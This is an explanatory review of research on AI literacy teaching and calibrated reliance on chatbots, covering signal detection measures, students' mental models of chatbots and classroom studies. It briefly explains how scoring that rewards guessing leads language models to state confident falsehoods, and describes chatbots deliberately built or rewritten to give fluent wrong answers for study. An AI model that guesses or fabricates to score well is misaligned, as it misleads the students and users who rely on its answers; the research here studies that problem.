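# Early AI literacy programmes and calibrated reliance on language models

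## What is calibrated reliance, and how can it be measured?

AI literacy programmes teach people how artificial intelligence works, where it fails and how to use it. The term covers any planned teaching of this kind, from a one-page text, such as one researchers tested in Estonia, to a full school course. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, schools have begun to teach about chatbots too, partly in the hope that students will learn calibrated reliance, which means accepting a chatbot's good answers and rejecting its bad ones. It is harder than it seems to tell whether the lessons achieve this or only make students warier or more confident, because several things that resemble calibrated reliance are easier to measure.

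AI literacy is a broad idea, and only part of it bears directly on whether a pupil should believe a model's answer. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) starts from the definition in the European Union's AI Act, which covers the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can do. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2021 scheme that divides AI literacy into four parts: understanding what AI is, using it, judging it and making things with it, and addressing the ethical questions it raises.

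The programmes are early in that they reach people early in their schooling and are the first to appear since ChatGPT did. There is less research on school pupils than on adults. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) review in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 studied lay people or online crowd workers, so judgements about thirteen-year-olds often have to use data from adults.

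The usual argument for teaching is that it improves students' beliefs about AI. Haritz and colleagues argue that people can only judge when to rely on a system if they have a roughly accurate picture of what it can do and where it fails, which would make calibration a problem of learning. But students already have a folk model, an everyday idea, formed without instruction, of what a chatbot is and how it produces answers. Adding facts to that model is fairly easy, but replacing or reorganising it, which psychologists call conceptual change, may not be. Even a student with an excellent understanding of chatbots still has to use it when deciding whether to rely on a particular answer.

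### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

A language model is a computer system trained to continue text, and a chatbot is a product that lets people converse with one. The model takes the text so far, including the student's question, calculates a probability for every fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The answer is the text the model has added by the time it stops. Many chatbots now also search the web and add what they find to the text, but the model still generates the answer in the same way.

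Developers first fit the model to a huge body of writing, then adjust it towards responses that people and tests score well. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why falsehoods would arise in the first stage even if every sentence in the training text were true. The model learns to spell because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the text, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, then by their calculation the model will state false dates for at least a fifth of the birthdays after the first stage. They asked a strong 2025 model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong.

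The second stage reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that answers "I don't know" when unsure. Human approval adds another pressure because raters prefer responses that agree with them, according to a summary of this research in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai et al., *Nature*, May 2026) makes a version of the argument about guessing and says that the problem persists in state-of-the-art models.

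Kalai and colleagues attribute language models' errors to fitting a model to the overall distribution of language, rather than to producing one word at a time, which human speakers also do. Models learn grammar and tone best, so a false date can read as smoothly as a true one, and polished writing is a poor guide to accuracy for students. A chatbot's error rate, meaning how often it goes wrong, also differs from one kind of task to another.

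### Four possible outcomes

A chatbot's answer is right or wrong, and the student accepts it or does not. That gives four outcomes.

| | Student accepts the answer | Student rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Calibrated reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Answer is wrong** | Over-reliance | Calibrated reliance |

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Checking is a little harder to place in the table. In the bottom row, where the answer is wrong, checking belongs with rejection, because a student who looks up the answer before using it has done what a teacher would want. In the top row, where the answer is right, a student who checks it and then keeps it has spent a little extra time but made no mistake.

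Researchers have not treated the table's two errors equally. Raees and Papangelis selected studies that measured this kind of behaviour, yet of the 22 experiments in their review, 13 reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance.

Both errors are older than chatbots. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people work with machines, describes how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. The case illustrates automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine without looking for evidence against it, or despite such evidence. The review also describes operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

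Lee and See also supply the term "calibration", which they define as the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. They call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. They distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. As a goal for teaching, calibrated reliance is about individual answers, because a student can correctly think that a chatbot is right about 80 per cent of the time and still have no idea which answers are wrong.

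### Trust and confidence are something else

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. Lee and See define trust as the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank client, who may distrust an adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option, or trust the adviser in general but reject a particular tip. The paper defines confidence as a person's belief that their own decision is correct, so a student's confidence concerns their own judgement, while their trust concerns the chatbot.

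Researchers usually measure trust and confidence with questionnaires on which people rate their own knowledge, trust or skill. Measuring reliance requires recording what people do with answers whose quality the researchers know. The two kinds of measure agree only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, so self-reported reliance accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. How often people follow advice also doesn't show whether they accept good advice and reject bad advice.

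Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, studied reliance in a setting closer to a classroom. They gave fifty undergraduates 14 programming problems, each with a chatbot's suggestion; eight suggestions were sound and six contained planted errors. Neither the students' self-rated AI literacy nor their general trust in AI, both recorded beforehand, correlated significantly with how many flawed suggestions they accepted. Their trust in the chatbot afterwards did (r = 0.44), and students who trusted it more had also relied on it less appropriately overall. Fifty students are too few to rule out a modest link with AI literacy. The correlation with later trust also doesn't show whether trust led students to accept flawed suggestions, since students who accepted them without noticing the errors may have trusted the chatbot more as a result.

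Confidence can differ just as much from performance. In the controlled study in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent on programming tasks, and they were often highly confident while missing defects with no visible signs. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures the gap by asking participants how many answers they think they got right, then subtracting the number they actually got right. A positive result means that they overestimated their performance. A programme that raised only students' confidence ratings would increase this difference.

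### Telling better judgement from more caution

If students accept fewer wrong answers in a test after a lesson on chatbot errors, they may have become better at spotting errors, but they may also have started rejecting more answers overall, including right ones. Rejecting more answers takes no skill, and a student who rejects every answer has an over-reliance of zero because they never accept a wrong one.

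Signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying decisions under uncertainty, can separate a student's judgement from their caution. In this model, each answer strikes the student as more or less convincing. Right answers tend to be more convincing than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The student accepts any answer that is convincing enough to pass a cut-off. Better judgement moves the two groups further apart, while more caution raises the cut-off, so that the student accepts fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

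The calculation needs two shares. Let H be the share of right answers that students accept, and F the share of wrong answers that they accept. F is then the rate of over-reliance, and 1 − H the rate of under-reliance. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. Then:

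d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is sensitivity, or how well a person tells right answers from wrong ones, regardless of any general tendency to accept or reject answers. It is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The second, c, is the criterion, which measures that general tendency. It is negative for someone who leans towards accepting and positive for someone who leans towards rejecting. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) apply the same formulas to people who receive advice from AI. Labels differ between studies, though, and Peh and colleagues count a caught error as the "hit", which reverses the scheme.

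In a hypothetical example, a class judges 200 chatbot answers, 100 right and 100 wrong. Before any teaching, the students accept 90 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones. Since z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.60) is 0.25, d' is 1.03, so the students have some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their c is −0.77, a strong tendency to accept answers. The school then tries a different lesson on each of two such classes. One lesson warns students that chatbots make things up. The other has them practise finding the claim in an answer that would be easiest to test, and testing it.

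| | H | F | d' | c | Correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before teaching | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.03 | −0.77 | 130 |
| After the warnings | 0.78 | 0.40 | 1.03 | −0.26 | 138 |
| After the practice | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.53 | −0.51 | 150 |

Over-reliance falls from 60 to 40 per cent in both classes, so a school that counted only accepted errors would rate the two lessons equally good. But the warnings did not improve students' sensitivity, which is their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Students who were warned lowered their cut-off for rejecting an answer, and they now reject 22 right answers instead of ten. Students who practised catch the same twenty extra errors without a similar rise in rejected right answers.

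The number of correct decisions, in the last column, can also mislead. In the class that heard warnings, it rises from 130 to 138, although the students are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They had been accepting far too many answers, and half the answers in the test are wrong, so becoming more suspicious of every answer raised their score. The same suspicion would not necessarily help with a chatbot that is usually right. The difference between H and F misleads in the same way, rising from 0.30 to 0.38 after the warnings, which is why the calculation converts H and F to z-scores first.

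Caution can still help. Students who accept nearly everything may well need a stricter cut-off, and the best cut-off depends on how often the chatbot errs and how much harm each kind of mistake does. But a shift in c is a change of policy that a teacher could bring about with one sentence, so a programme that claims to teach judgement has to show a rise in d'. Peh and colleagues, whose institute is developing a commercial test of AI skills, likewise argue that scoring only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, and that the remedy is to mix true but surprising statements with the false ones.

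The problem also occurs in real experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper cautions against interpreting the overall gain as an improved ability to tell good advice from bad.

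People do not always start out accepting too much AI advice. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets in which adults, from dermatologists to crowd workers, judged such things as skin lesions, faked videos and hotel reviews with advice from an AI. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 34 per cent of the time if it was right and 20 per cent of the time if it was wrong. Applying the formulas to these averages gives a d' of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, which indicate weak discernment and a marked lean towards rejection. Warnings would push such people further towards rejection. The figures cover only cases of disagreement, and most of the tasks are unlike asking a chatbot for homework help, so they cannot be used to predict how schoolchildren would behave. They do show that teachers need to check whether pupils over-rely on AI before teaching them to rely on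 it less.

The formulas assume that impressions of right and wrong answers are equally spread out. If they aren't, a change of cut-off alone can shift d' up or down. Small tests are a more common problem. With six wrong answers, as in the experiment by Pitts and colleagues, a single decision changes a student's F by 17 percentage points, and a student who accepts none of them has an F of zero, for which z has no finite value. Researchers deal with this by pooling students or applying a small correction, but one student's d' from a short quiz means very little.

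### What the student thought first

H and F also leave out what the student would have answered alone. A student who already knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia may not be relying on a chatbot at all when they accept its answer. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. They exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, and calculate two shares from the rest, both of which would be 1 for someone who always judged correctly whether to take the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept the right answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

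They tested this on 200 online participants who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with advice from an AI designed to be right in exactly half of the cases. Without explanations, participants accepted correct advice that contradicted them only 30 per cent of the time and resisted incorrect advice 72 per cent of the time. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised the first figure to 39 per cent, at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and left the second roughly unchanged. A single accuracy score would not have shown that participants were much better at resisting incorrect advice than at accepting correct advice.

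Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 asked participants for a first answer. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, argue that this method suits education badly because students often go to a chatbot when they have no answer yet, so there is nothing to compare. In their own study of 315 conversations between university students and ChatGPT, they instead coded whether the chatbot's response was correct, whether it addressed the question, whether the student followed it and whether the student's final answer was correct. The objection is fair for everyday study, but researchers testing a lesson choose the questions and can ask for a first answer. H and F can still be used when students have no first answer to give.

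### Getting it right and learning something

A student who copies down a chatbot's correct solution to an algebra problem shows calibrated reliance by every measure above, but may have learned no algebra. Berger and colleagues point to early evidence from education that people learn less when they use AI as a crutch, and to other work that found better results when people first tried to solve the problem themselves. A teacher could therefore reasonably tell a class not to use a chatbot even if it were never wrong.

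Calibrated reliance concerns whether people end up with correct answers, so a lesson can improve it without helping students learn. A lesson can also help students learn but make their reliance worse, for instance by persuading them to work through problems alone and ignore good advice. Still, knowing the subject may improve reliance. In the study by Pitts and colleagues, students who rated their own programming knowledge more highly relied on the chatbot more appropriately (r = 0.37), and the correlation was stronger for not dismissing its good suggestions. If that holds beyond one small group of computing students, some of what looks like skill with chatbots is knowledge of the subject, which a programme about AI does not teach.

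## What do students think a chatbot is?

Students tend to explain chatbots by comparing them to things they know better. Five folk models cover most of what researchers report or look for: a database of stored answers, a search engine, a program whose answers people typed in, a thinking person or friend, and an authority that knows everything. Students often mix these models. *Testing, Socializing, Exploring* (Belghith, Mahdavi Goloujeh and colleagues, 2024), a museum study, quotes a 12-year-old who said of ChatGPT, "It's like Google but it talks to you in first person".

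### A store of answers

University students often describe a chatbot as something that looks answers up. In *Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content* (Sadidi and Prestel, 2024), 39 trainee physics teachers in Germany, with an average age of 22, evaluated ChatGPT's teaching plans in spring 2023. Nobody asked the trainees how ChatGPT worked, but they revealed their ideas about it as they talked and wrote. The most common idea was that it was a database ("It's just a database", one said), while others compared it to Google. None described a language model in any detail. The paper gives no counts, so it's unclear how much more common the database idea was.

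*How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) found that most beginning programmers who gave an example of how a code-writing model worked described a keyword lookup. This resembled the dictionaries in their introductory course, which are tables that return a stored value for a given key. It made little difference that 73 per cent had heard of GPT-3 or of coding tools built on such models.

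*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) reports that students most commonly used ChatGPT to retrieve information quickly, often by pasting in homework questions. This is consistent with thinking that a chatbot is a search engine, but people can use a chatbot this way without believing that.

There is less evidence that students think people typed the answers in. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) summarises the closest evidence, earlier research in which users of an information-seeking chatbot commonly expected it to follow rigid rules, such as a decision tree. That belief is related, but the finding doesn't show how many students think a person wrote each reply in advance.

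### Someone who knows

Younger children are more likely to treat a chatbot as a companion. In *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, Jayathilake and Ma (2026) reviewed 35 studies of under-18s who used chatbots based on language models. They identified four things that encourage anthropomorphism, or attributing human characteristics to something that isn't human: a human-like persona, help that adapts to the child, supportive companionship and a non-human character, such as a fantasy figure. The last suggests that a chatbot can seem human through its conversation alone.

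The review also groups the results of anthropomorphism into five kinds. Children responded to chatbots socially and morally in contradictory ways, formed social ties of varying depth, tested social boundaries and gave human explanations when a conversation broke down. They also held two views of the chatbot at once, which the review calls dual consciousness. A child who talks to a chatbot as a friend may therefore also know that it is a machine. Developers designed many of these chatbots as storytellers or companions, so the review is better evidence of the responses that design can evoke than of how many children think ChatGPT is a person.

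A chatbot can also seem like an expert. In *Ask Me Anything*, Vahedian Movahed and Martin (2025) let 63 pupils at an American school question a chatbot about astronomy, dinosaurs or sneakers for three to ten minutes in spring 2023. Twenty-three were first-graders aged about seven, and the rest were roughly 12 to 14. They called the chatbot "knowledgeable" and "smart", and generally trusted its answers. Some tested it first. One seventh-grader, who already knew the answers, asked how big a T. rex was and which dinosaurs could fly, and concluded from the correct replies that the chatbot was credible. The researchers had instructed the model to answer as an expert in the chosen topic, which may have made it seem more authoritative.

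Some teenagers recognise that chatbots make mistakes. Most of the Chinese middle-school students in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) gave chatbots fairly high trust ratings, but in interviews some described invented references and distorted answers about less common topics in Chinese literature, history and philosophy.

### From young children to undergraduates

These studies used different questions and covered different age groups, so they give only a rough picture of how students' ideas change as they grow up. For the youngest, Vahedian Movahed and Martin cite research by Hoffman and colleagues, which found from parents' reports that younger children were more likely than older ones to treat conversational agents as people.

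For the museum study, in April 2023, Belghith and colleagues put 24 children aged 10 to 14 into nine small groups, gave each group 10 to 15 minutes with ChatGPT and recorded what the children typed and said to one another. Only three children showed any sign of having come across it before. Four groups mainly tested it, one of them with a trick question about the date originally planned for the Normandy landings. Three groups treated it more as a companion, asking for its favourite colour or whether it was a boy or a girl. The other two were mostly interested in what it could produce.

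The researchers extracted 57 statements about AI from these conversations. Of these, 15 concerned what AI is, 33 what it can do and eight or nine (the paper gives both figures) how it works. They classed every statement about how AI works as a misconception. One child thought that ChatGPT was "connected to Google", and another wasn't sure whether making an AI meant writing code or building a physical object that could talk. This classification is a little harsh, because the misconceptions also included a remark that "it types so fast" and a complaint that ChatGPT overused its disclaimer. Two children had also correctly noticed that ChatGPT lacked up-to-date information.

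In the largest survey, *GenAI-101*, Rismanchian, Babar and Doroudi (2025) questioned 568 undergraduates in the United States in March and May 2024. The students answered 14 multiple-choice questions testing their knowledge of language models, then rated, on a five-point scale, how likely a chatbot was to do each of 17 tasks correctly. To check these ratings, the researchers gave each task five times to ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini and converted the average success rate to the same scale. They counted students as overestimating the chatbots if they rated them more than one point above their score.

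Students overestimated the chatbots more often than they underestimated them. Eighty-four per cent said it was "very likely" that a chatbot could list five words that each contain two a's, but the chatbots tended to suggest words like "banana", which has three. Forty-four per cent of ChatGPT-3.5 users thought it was likely to name the winner of the 2024 Super Bowl, although its training data ended before the game and it could not search the web. Students who scored higher on the knowledge questions overestimated less, but a single survey cannot show that their knowledge was the reason.

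Rismanchian and colleagues then sorted the students into three groups by their pattern of answers. One group, 28 per cent of the sample, saw chatbots as partly human-like and partly retrieval systems. These students typically said that chatbots multiply step by step, make slips "similar to humans", and write code by searching a database for the best match. They rated chatbots "very likely" to succeed at most of the tasks.

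Ganguly, Garika and Johri (2026), in *Uncovering Students' Mental Models of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used drawings instead of a quiz. They collected 64 concept maps, diagrams that link ideas with lines, from undergraduates on a technology ethics course. The researchers identified five types of mental model:

- a technical process model
- an educational tool model
- a transition model
- a consequence-aware model
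- an integrated model

Across all five, the maps consisted mostly of declarative knowledge, such as the names of tools and what people use them for. They contained less procedural knowledge (how the technology works) and less conditional knowledge (when and why to use it). These categories do not match the five folk models, partly because the students were mapping how AI is used, not how it works. The maps suggest that many undergraduates know a lot of facts about AI but little about how it produces an answer. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) similarly concludes that students often don't fully understand why chatbots make things up.

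The studies suggest that older students are less likely to think of a chatbot as a friend and more likely to think of it as something that looks up answers. Some still think of it as human-like, however. None of the beginning programmers described the model as sentient, but some of the trainee teachers spoke of what ChatGPT "knows", and more than a quarter of the undergraduates in the survey tended to choose the answer that likened its arithmetic to a person's.

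### Chatbots built to be wrong

Children may also mean something different from adults when they call a chatbot trustworthy. Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues investigated this in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) by asking 115 learners to build their own. The learners were 76 second- and third-graders, 24 middle-school students aged 10 to 13, and 15 high-school students aged 14 to 18. They made 119 chatbots, giving each one a purpose, a personality and rules, then setting four sliders to low, medium or high. The confidence slider changed only how certain the chatbot sounded, from "I'm not sure, but..." to "The answer is...". The transparency slider controlled how openly it explained its reasoning and limits.

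Younger students made their chatbots sound more certain. On a scale from 1 to 3, the average confidence setting was 2.68 in elementary school, 2.62 in middle school and 2.29 in high school. The average transparency setting rose with age, from 2.18 to 2.28 to 2.59. High-school students' settings differed significantly from those of both younger groups on each slider.

Middle-school students built 34 chatbots for hobbies and fun, and they designed five of these to give incorrect answers and another five to talk nonsense or go off topic. One student's stated purpose began, "Intentionally give incorrect answers for entertainment, games, and AI testing". Another student turned a misleading chatbot's confidence "way up" so that it would sound right even when it wasn't, but set an academic chatbot's confidence to medium so that it would accept corrections.

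Even so, some makers considered such chatbots trustworthy. A student who had built one to mislead and another to teach science called both "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do pretty well". This is a coherent use of the word, but a chatbot can be trustworthy in this sense and still give false answers. The chatbots also didn't always do what they were meant to do. When the researchers had an AI model rate how closely replies followed each design, middle-school hobby chatbots scored 2.56 out of 4, the lowest of any group.

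Students of different ages judged a chatbot's trustworthiness differently. One teacher reported that an elementary-school class did not trust a chatbot based on a story character because he "ate a whole picnic", while high-school students more often wanted a chatbot to admit its limits. Age may not be the cause of these differences, because the groups also attended different programmes. The elementary pupils attended a three-week summer programme, the middle-school students a two-day camp and the high-school students a six-week online course. Ozturk and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory.

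### How the question shapes the answer

Many students may have no settled theory of chatbots until a researcher asks for one, and they can then take one from the researcher's wording. At the museum, Belghith and colleagues introduced ChatGPT as a chatbot that "can hold conversations just like humans", which may help explain why some children then treated it as a person.

Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem. Rismanchian and colleagues based their wrong options on misconceptions from earlier research, including the ideas that chatbots reason like humans or search the web. A student with no idea how chatbots multiply could pick the human-like option because it sounded sensible, and the survey would record a belief the student had only just formed. The number of groups was also partly the researchers' choice, since they settled on three after one standard method suggested eight.

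The platform that Ozturk and colleagues built may have taught students that clear instructions stop a chatbot from making things up. Whenever it rated a student's design as unclear or inconsistent, it secretly rewrote the chatbot's replies to be fluent but wrong, and it stopped once the design improved. One student added a rule to "always double-check information" and found that it "helped a lot". Clearer rules could stop the planted errors on this platform, but other chatbots can make things up even when their instructions are well written.

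Open questions avoid some of these problems. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), first-year computing students in Finland explained in their own words why language models produce strange or incorrect text, before their course had covered the subject. The researchers sorted the explanations into eight categories. Unprompted remarks, like those of the German trainees, avoid the problems even better but are harder to interpret. One trainee said that "he looks up" what is relevant. In English, "he" suggests a person, but "Chatbot" is a masculine noun in German, so speakers would normally call it "he".

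### When a misconception comes true

A 13-year-old at the museum said that ChatGPT "has to search through the web". This was wrong in April 2023, because the version he was using had no web access and its training data ended in September 2021. In 2026 many chatbots search the web, so the same statement is often right.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that whether a belief about a chatbot's abilities is a misconception depends on the tool, its version and the user's subscription. They use running code as an example. In 2023 OpenAI gave paying users of GPT-4 the option of a tool that runs Python programs, and later switched it on by default. Two students could therefore both have believed that ChatGPT could run code, and only the one with the tool would have been right.

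Tests of AI knowledge can become outdated in the same way. Ozturk and colleagues used a quiz that counts searching online as a wrong answer to how a chatbot completed the sentence "The capital of France is..." The marking is defensible because the question specifies next-word prediction, but the older students built their chatbots on a platform that offered web search. Estimates of what chatbots can do also become outdated. Students who expected a chatbot to find words with two a's overestimated the models of early 2024, but they would be right about the strongest models of 2026.

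Students who correctly believe that a chatbot searches the web can also misunderstand its answers. The model writes the reply itself and can get a source wrong. A member of O'Brien's team met a colleague who believed that uploading a data file to a chatbot would stop it from making anything up about those data. Uploading the file would probably help, but the chatbot could still make things up.

### What each folk model predicts about errors

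A folk model matters for calibrated reliance because it implies which answers need checking. All five give some misleading advice.

| Folk model | When an error seems likely | Where this misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Database | The stored fact is missing or out of date | A model can invent an answer instead of returning nothing |
| Search engine | The web pages are unreliable | A model may not have searched, or may misreport a good page |
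| Typed-in answers | Nobody foresaw the question, or an author made a mistake | Chatbots can answer questions nobody foresaw and get ordinary ones wrong |
| Thinking person or friend | The question is hard for people, or the reply sounds unsure | Some tasks that people find easy have defeated chatbots, and a false answer can sound certain |
| All-knowing authority | Almost never | Correct answers about familiar facts say little about obscure ones |

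The database model is partly right, since chatbots tend to be less reliable on obscure topics, as one of the Chinese teenagers noticed. But a database would return the same answer every time, whereas the beginning programmers were frustrated to get different programs from the same request. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a database can't explain this, and has no reason to ask a question twice to see whether the answer changes.

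When asked at the museum to multiply 1, 2, 3, 8 and 555, ChatGPT replied that "using a calculator" the result was 33,120. The correct answer is 26,640. A student who thought of the chatbot as an ordinary computer would have had no reason to check, whereas one who imagined a person doing long multiplication might have expected a mistake. But imagining a person would not have prepared students for ChatGPT's trouble with the words containing two a's, which most people can find easily.

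A student can test a chatbot and still hold the authority model, as the seventh-grader who asked about dinosaurs did. Children can only test a chatbot on facts they already know, which are often well known and appear many times in its training text. Correct answers about T. rex are therefore weak evidence that the chatbot will be right about a little-known fossil.

Folk models also affect how people interpret the errors they notice. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro in which users with a background in computer science, or long experience of language models, treated a nonsensical reply as a machine error and carried on. Novices found it uncanny and thought the model had acted of its own accord. At the museum, a ten-year-old called ChatGPT a "liar". Lying would mean that it had the right answer and was hiding it, so pressing it for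 the truth would make sense, but if it has no right answer to give, pressing it may only produce another wrong one.

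## How do untaught students handle wrong answers, and do their beliefs explain it?

*Inside Middle Schoolers' Take on AI* (Klein, 2025) describes research from Texas Christian University in which American middle-school students were well aware that AI gets facts wrong. A student can know this and still not recognise a particular wrong answer. Several teams have observed how students handle good and bad answers without teaching them first, though some students may have had lessons about AI elsewhere.

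### Vague answers in a science lesson

The study closest to ordinary schoolwork is *The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 six science problems each and an hour with ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of the chatbot. Each problem came on paper with a suggested question for the chatbot. Some suggestions were precise and supplied the context, while others were vague. The pupils said whether they thought the suggestion was good, then used it or wrote their own question. They rated every reply from 1 (no useful information) to 3 (the information they needed), then explained the science in their own words in at most three sentences.

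The researchers sorted the replies into high-level ones, which explained a mechanism or otherwise helped with the problem, and low-level ones, which were vague, circular or offered an isolated fact. A low-level reply was not necessarily false, so the experiment measured only something close to over-reliance. The share of low-level replies was 16 per cent after the good suggested questions, 69 per cent after the vague ones and 61 per cent after questions that pupils wrote themselves.

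Pupils rated 75.9 per cent of the high-level replies as useful, and 71.4 per cent of the low-level ones. Their average sensitivity (d') was 0.07, indistinguishable from guessing. The two percentages imply a criterion (c) of about −0.6, meaning pupils clearly leaned towards accepting whatever the chatbot produced.

These figures may slightly understate how well the pupils judged the replies. The researchers counted a rating of 2 as acceptance, but a 2 meant that the reply gave general or incomplete information and did not fully help. Pupils who noticed that a reply was vague could reasonably have given it a 2, so some of those counted as accepting vague replies may have noticed the problem. Counting only 3s as acceptance might have shown more discernment.

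What the pupils did next is harder to explain away. Only 14 of the 63 asked any follow-up questions, which made up 22 of the roughly 400 questions the class sent to ChatGPT. On average, pupils gave a good explanation for about half of the problems, although the researchers considered every problem solvable with well-chosen questions.

### False answers at university

Pitts and colleagues planted outright errors in 43 per cent of the programming suggestions they gave undergraduates. Some errors were as small as a missing parenthesis, and others were faults of logic, such as a loop with the wrong condition. The paper gives correlations that show which students went wrong more often, but it does not report the overall share of flawed suggestions that students accepted.

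Nothing the students reported before the task significantly predicted how many flawed suggestions they would accept, not even their worries about incorrect advice and blind trust. Students who rated their programming knowledge more highly rejected fewer good suggestions (r = −0.44), but they did not accept significantly fewer bad ones. Students who said after the task that they had taken suggestions too readily had in fact accepted more of the flawed ones (r = 0.36). This suggests that they had some awareness of their over-reliance, but perhaps only after the task.

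Zheng and colleagues studied errors that ChatGPT made on its own rather than planted ones. In autumn 2023 they let students at a private American university use ChatGPT-4 for half an hour of a regular study session, in place of the fellow students who normally helped them. The 182 students who tried it worked on quiz problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health. ChatGPT made a factual error or contradicted itself in 17.8 per cent of the 315 conversations.

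The researchers concluded that the students did not over-rely on ChatGPT. Students ignored good advice and got the problem wrong in 46 conversations, and followed wrong advice and got it wrong in only 13. But ChatGPT gave good (right and relevant) advice in 212 conversations and wrong advice in only 56, so the two mistakes were about equally common as a share of the chances to make them (22 and 23 per cent).

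Students followed right and relevant advice in 131 of the 212 conversations (62 per cent) and wrong advice in 30 of the 56 (54 per cent). That gives a d', a measure of how well they told good advice from bad, of about 0.2, but with so few wrong answers the difference could be due to chance. The rate for wrong answers is close to the 52.1 per cent that researchers found among students in Estonia.

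There is reason to treat these numbers as rough. Of the students' 30 attempts that followed wrong advice, 17 still ended in the correct answer, a slightly higher rate than for attempts that followed right advice (65 of 131). This would be odd if the advice had been wrong in every case. Another AI model, GPT-4o, labelled the conversations, and its labels matched human experts' labels in a little over 85 per cent of the cases checked. It was told to mark a whole conversation as wrong if any part contained a wrong answer, so some conversations marked wrong probably also included good advice.

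Neither the French pupils nor the American university students showed much ability to tell good answers from poor ones. The pupils accepted about three-quarters of all answers, while the students ignored ChatGPT almost half the time. A warning could therefore have helped the pupils more than the students, who were already rejecting a good deal of sound advice.

### From treating it as a person to trusting it

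The usual explanation for misplaced trust is that students misunderstand the machine. *Generative AI as a lab partner* (2024) reports that in a high-school physics laboratory, most groups of students seemed to take ChatGPT's answers as true, except where they knew enough physics to judge them. The researchers suggest this may be connected to the way students sometimes spoke of ChatGPT as if it were human. Two groups argued instead that its reliability depended on its training data, which is closer to how a language model works.

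If the researchers are right, persuading students that a chatbot is a machine should make them judge its answers better. A case study of a few groups can't test this, because students who understand training data may differ from their classmates in many other ways. The better test is to choose at random which people to persuade and see whether their behaviour changes too.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two such experiments on American adults without specialist knowledge of computing. The researchers made three videos, each under five minutes long, with the same narrator, similar graphics and the same short account of how language models learn from data. The videos differed only in the part that presented language models as machines (by explaining the mechanism that generates text),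 as tools (by explaining which tasks they suit) or as companions with intentions of their own.

In the first experiment, in November 2024, 470 people watched one of the videos or none, then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models possessed each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired. Those who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else. Their ratings were higher for cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, and for emotional ones, but not for bodily ones. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn their own conclusions from it.

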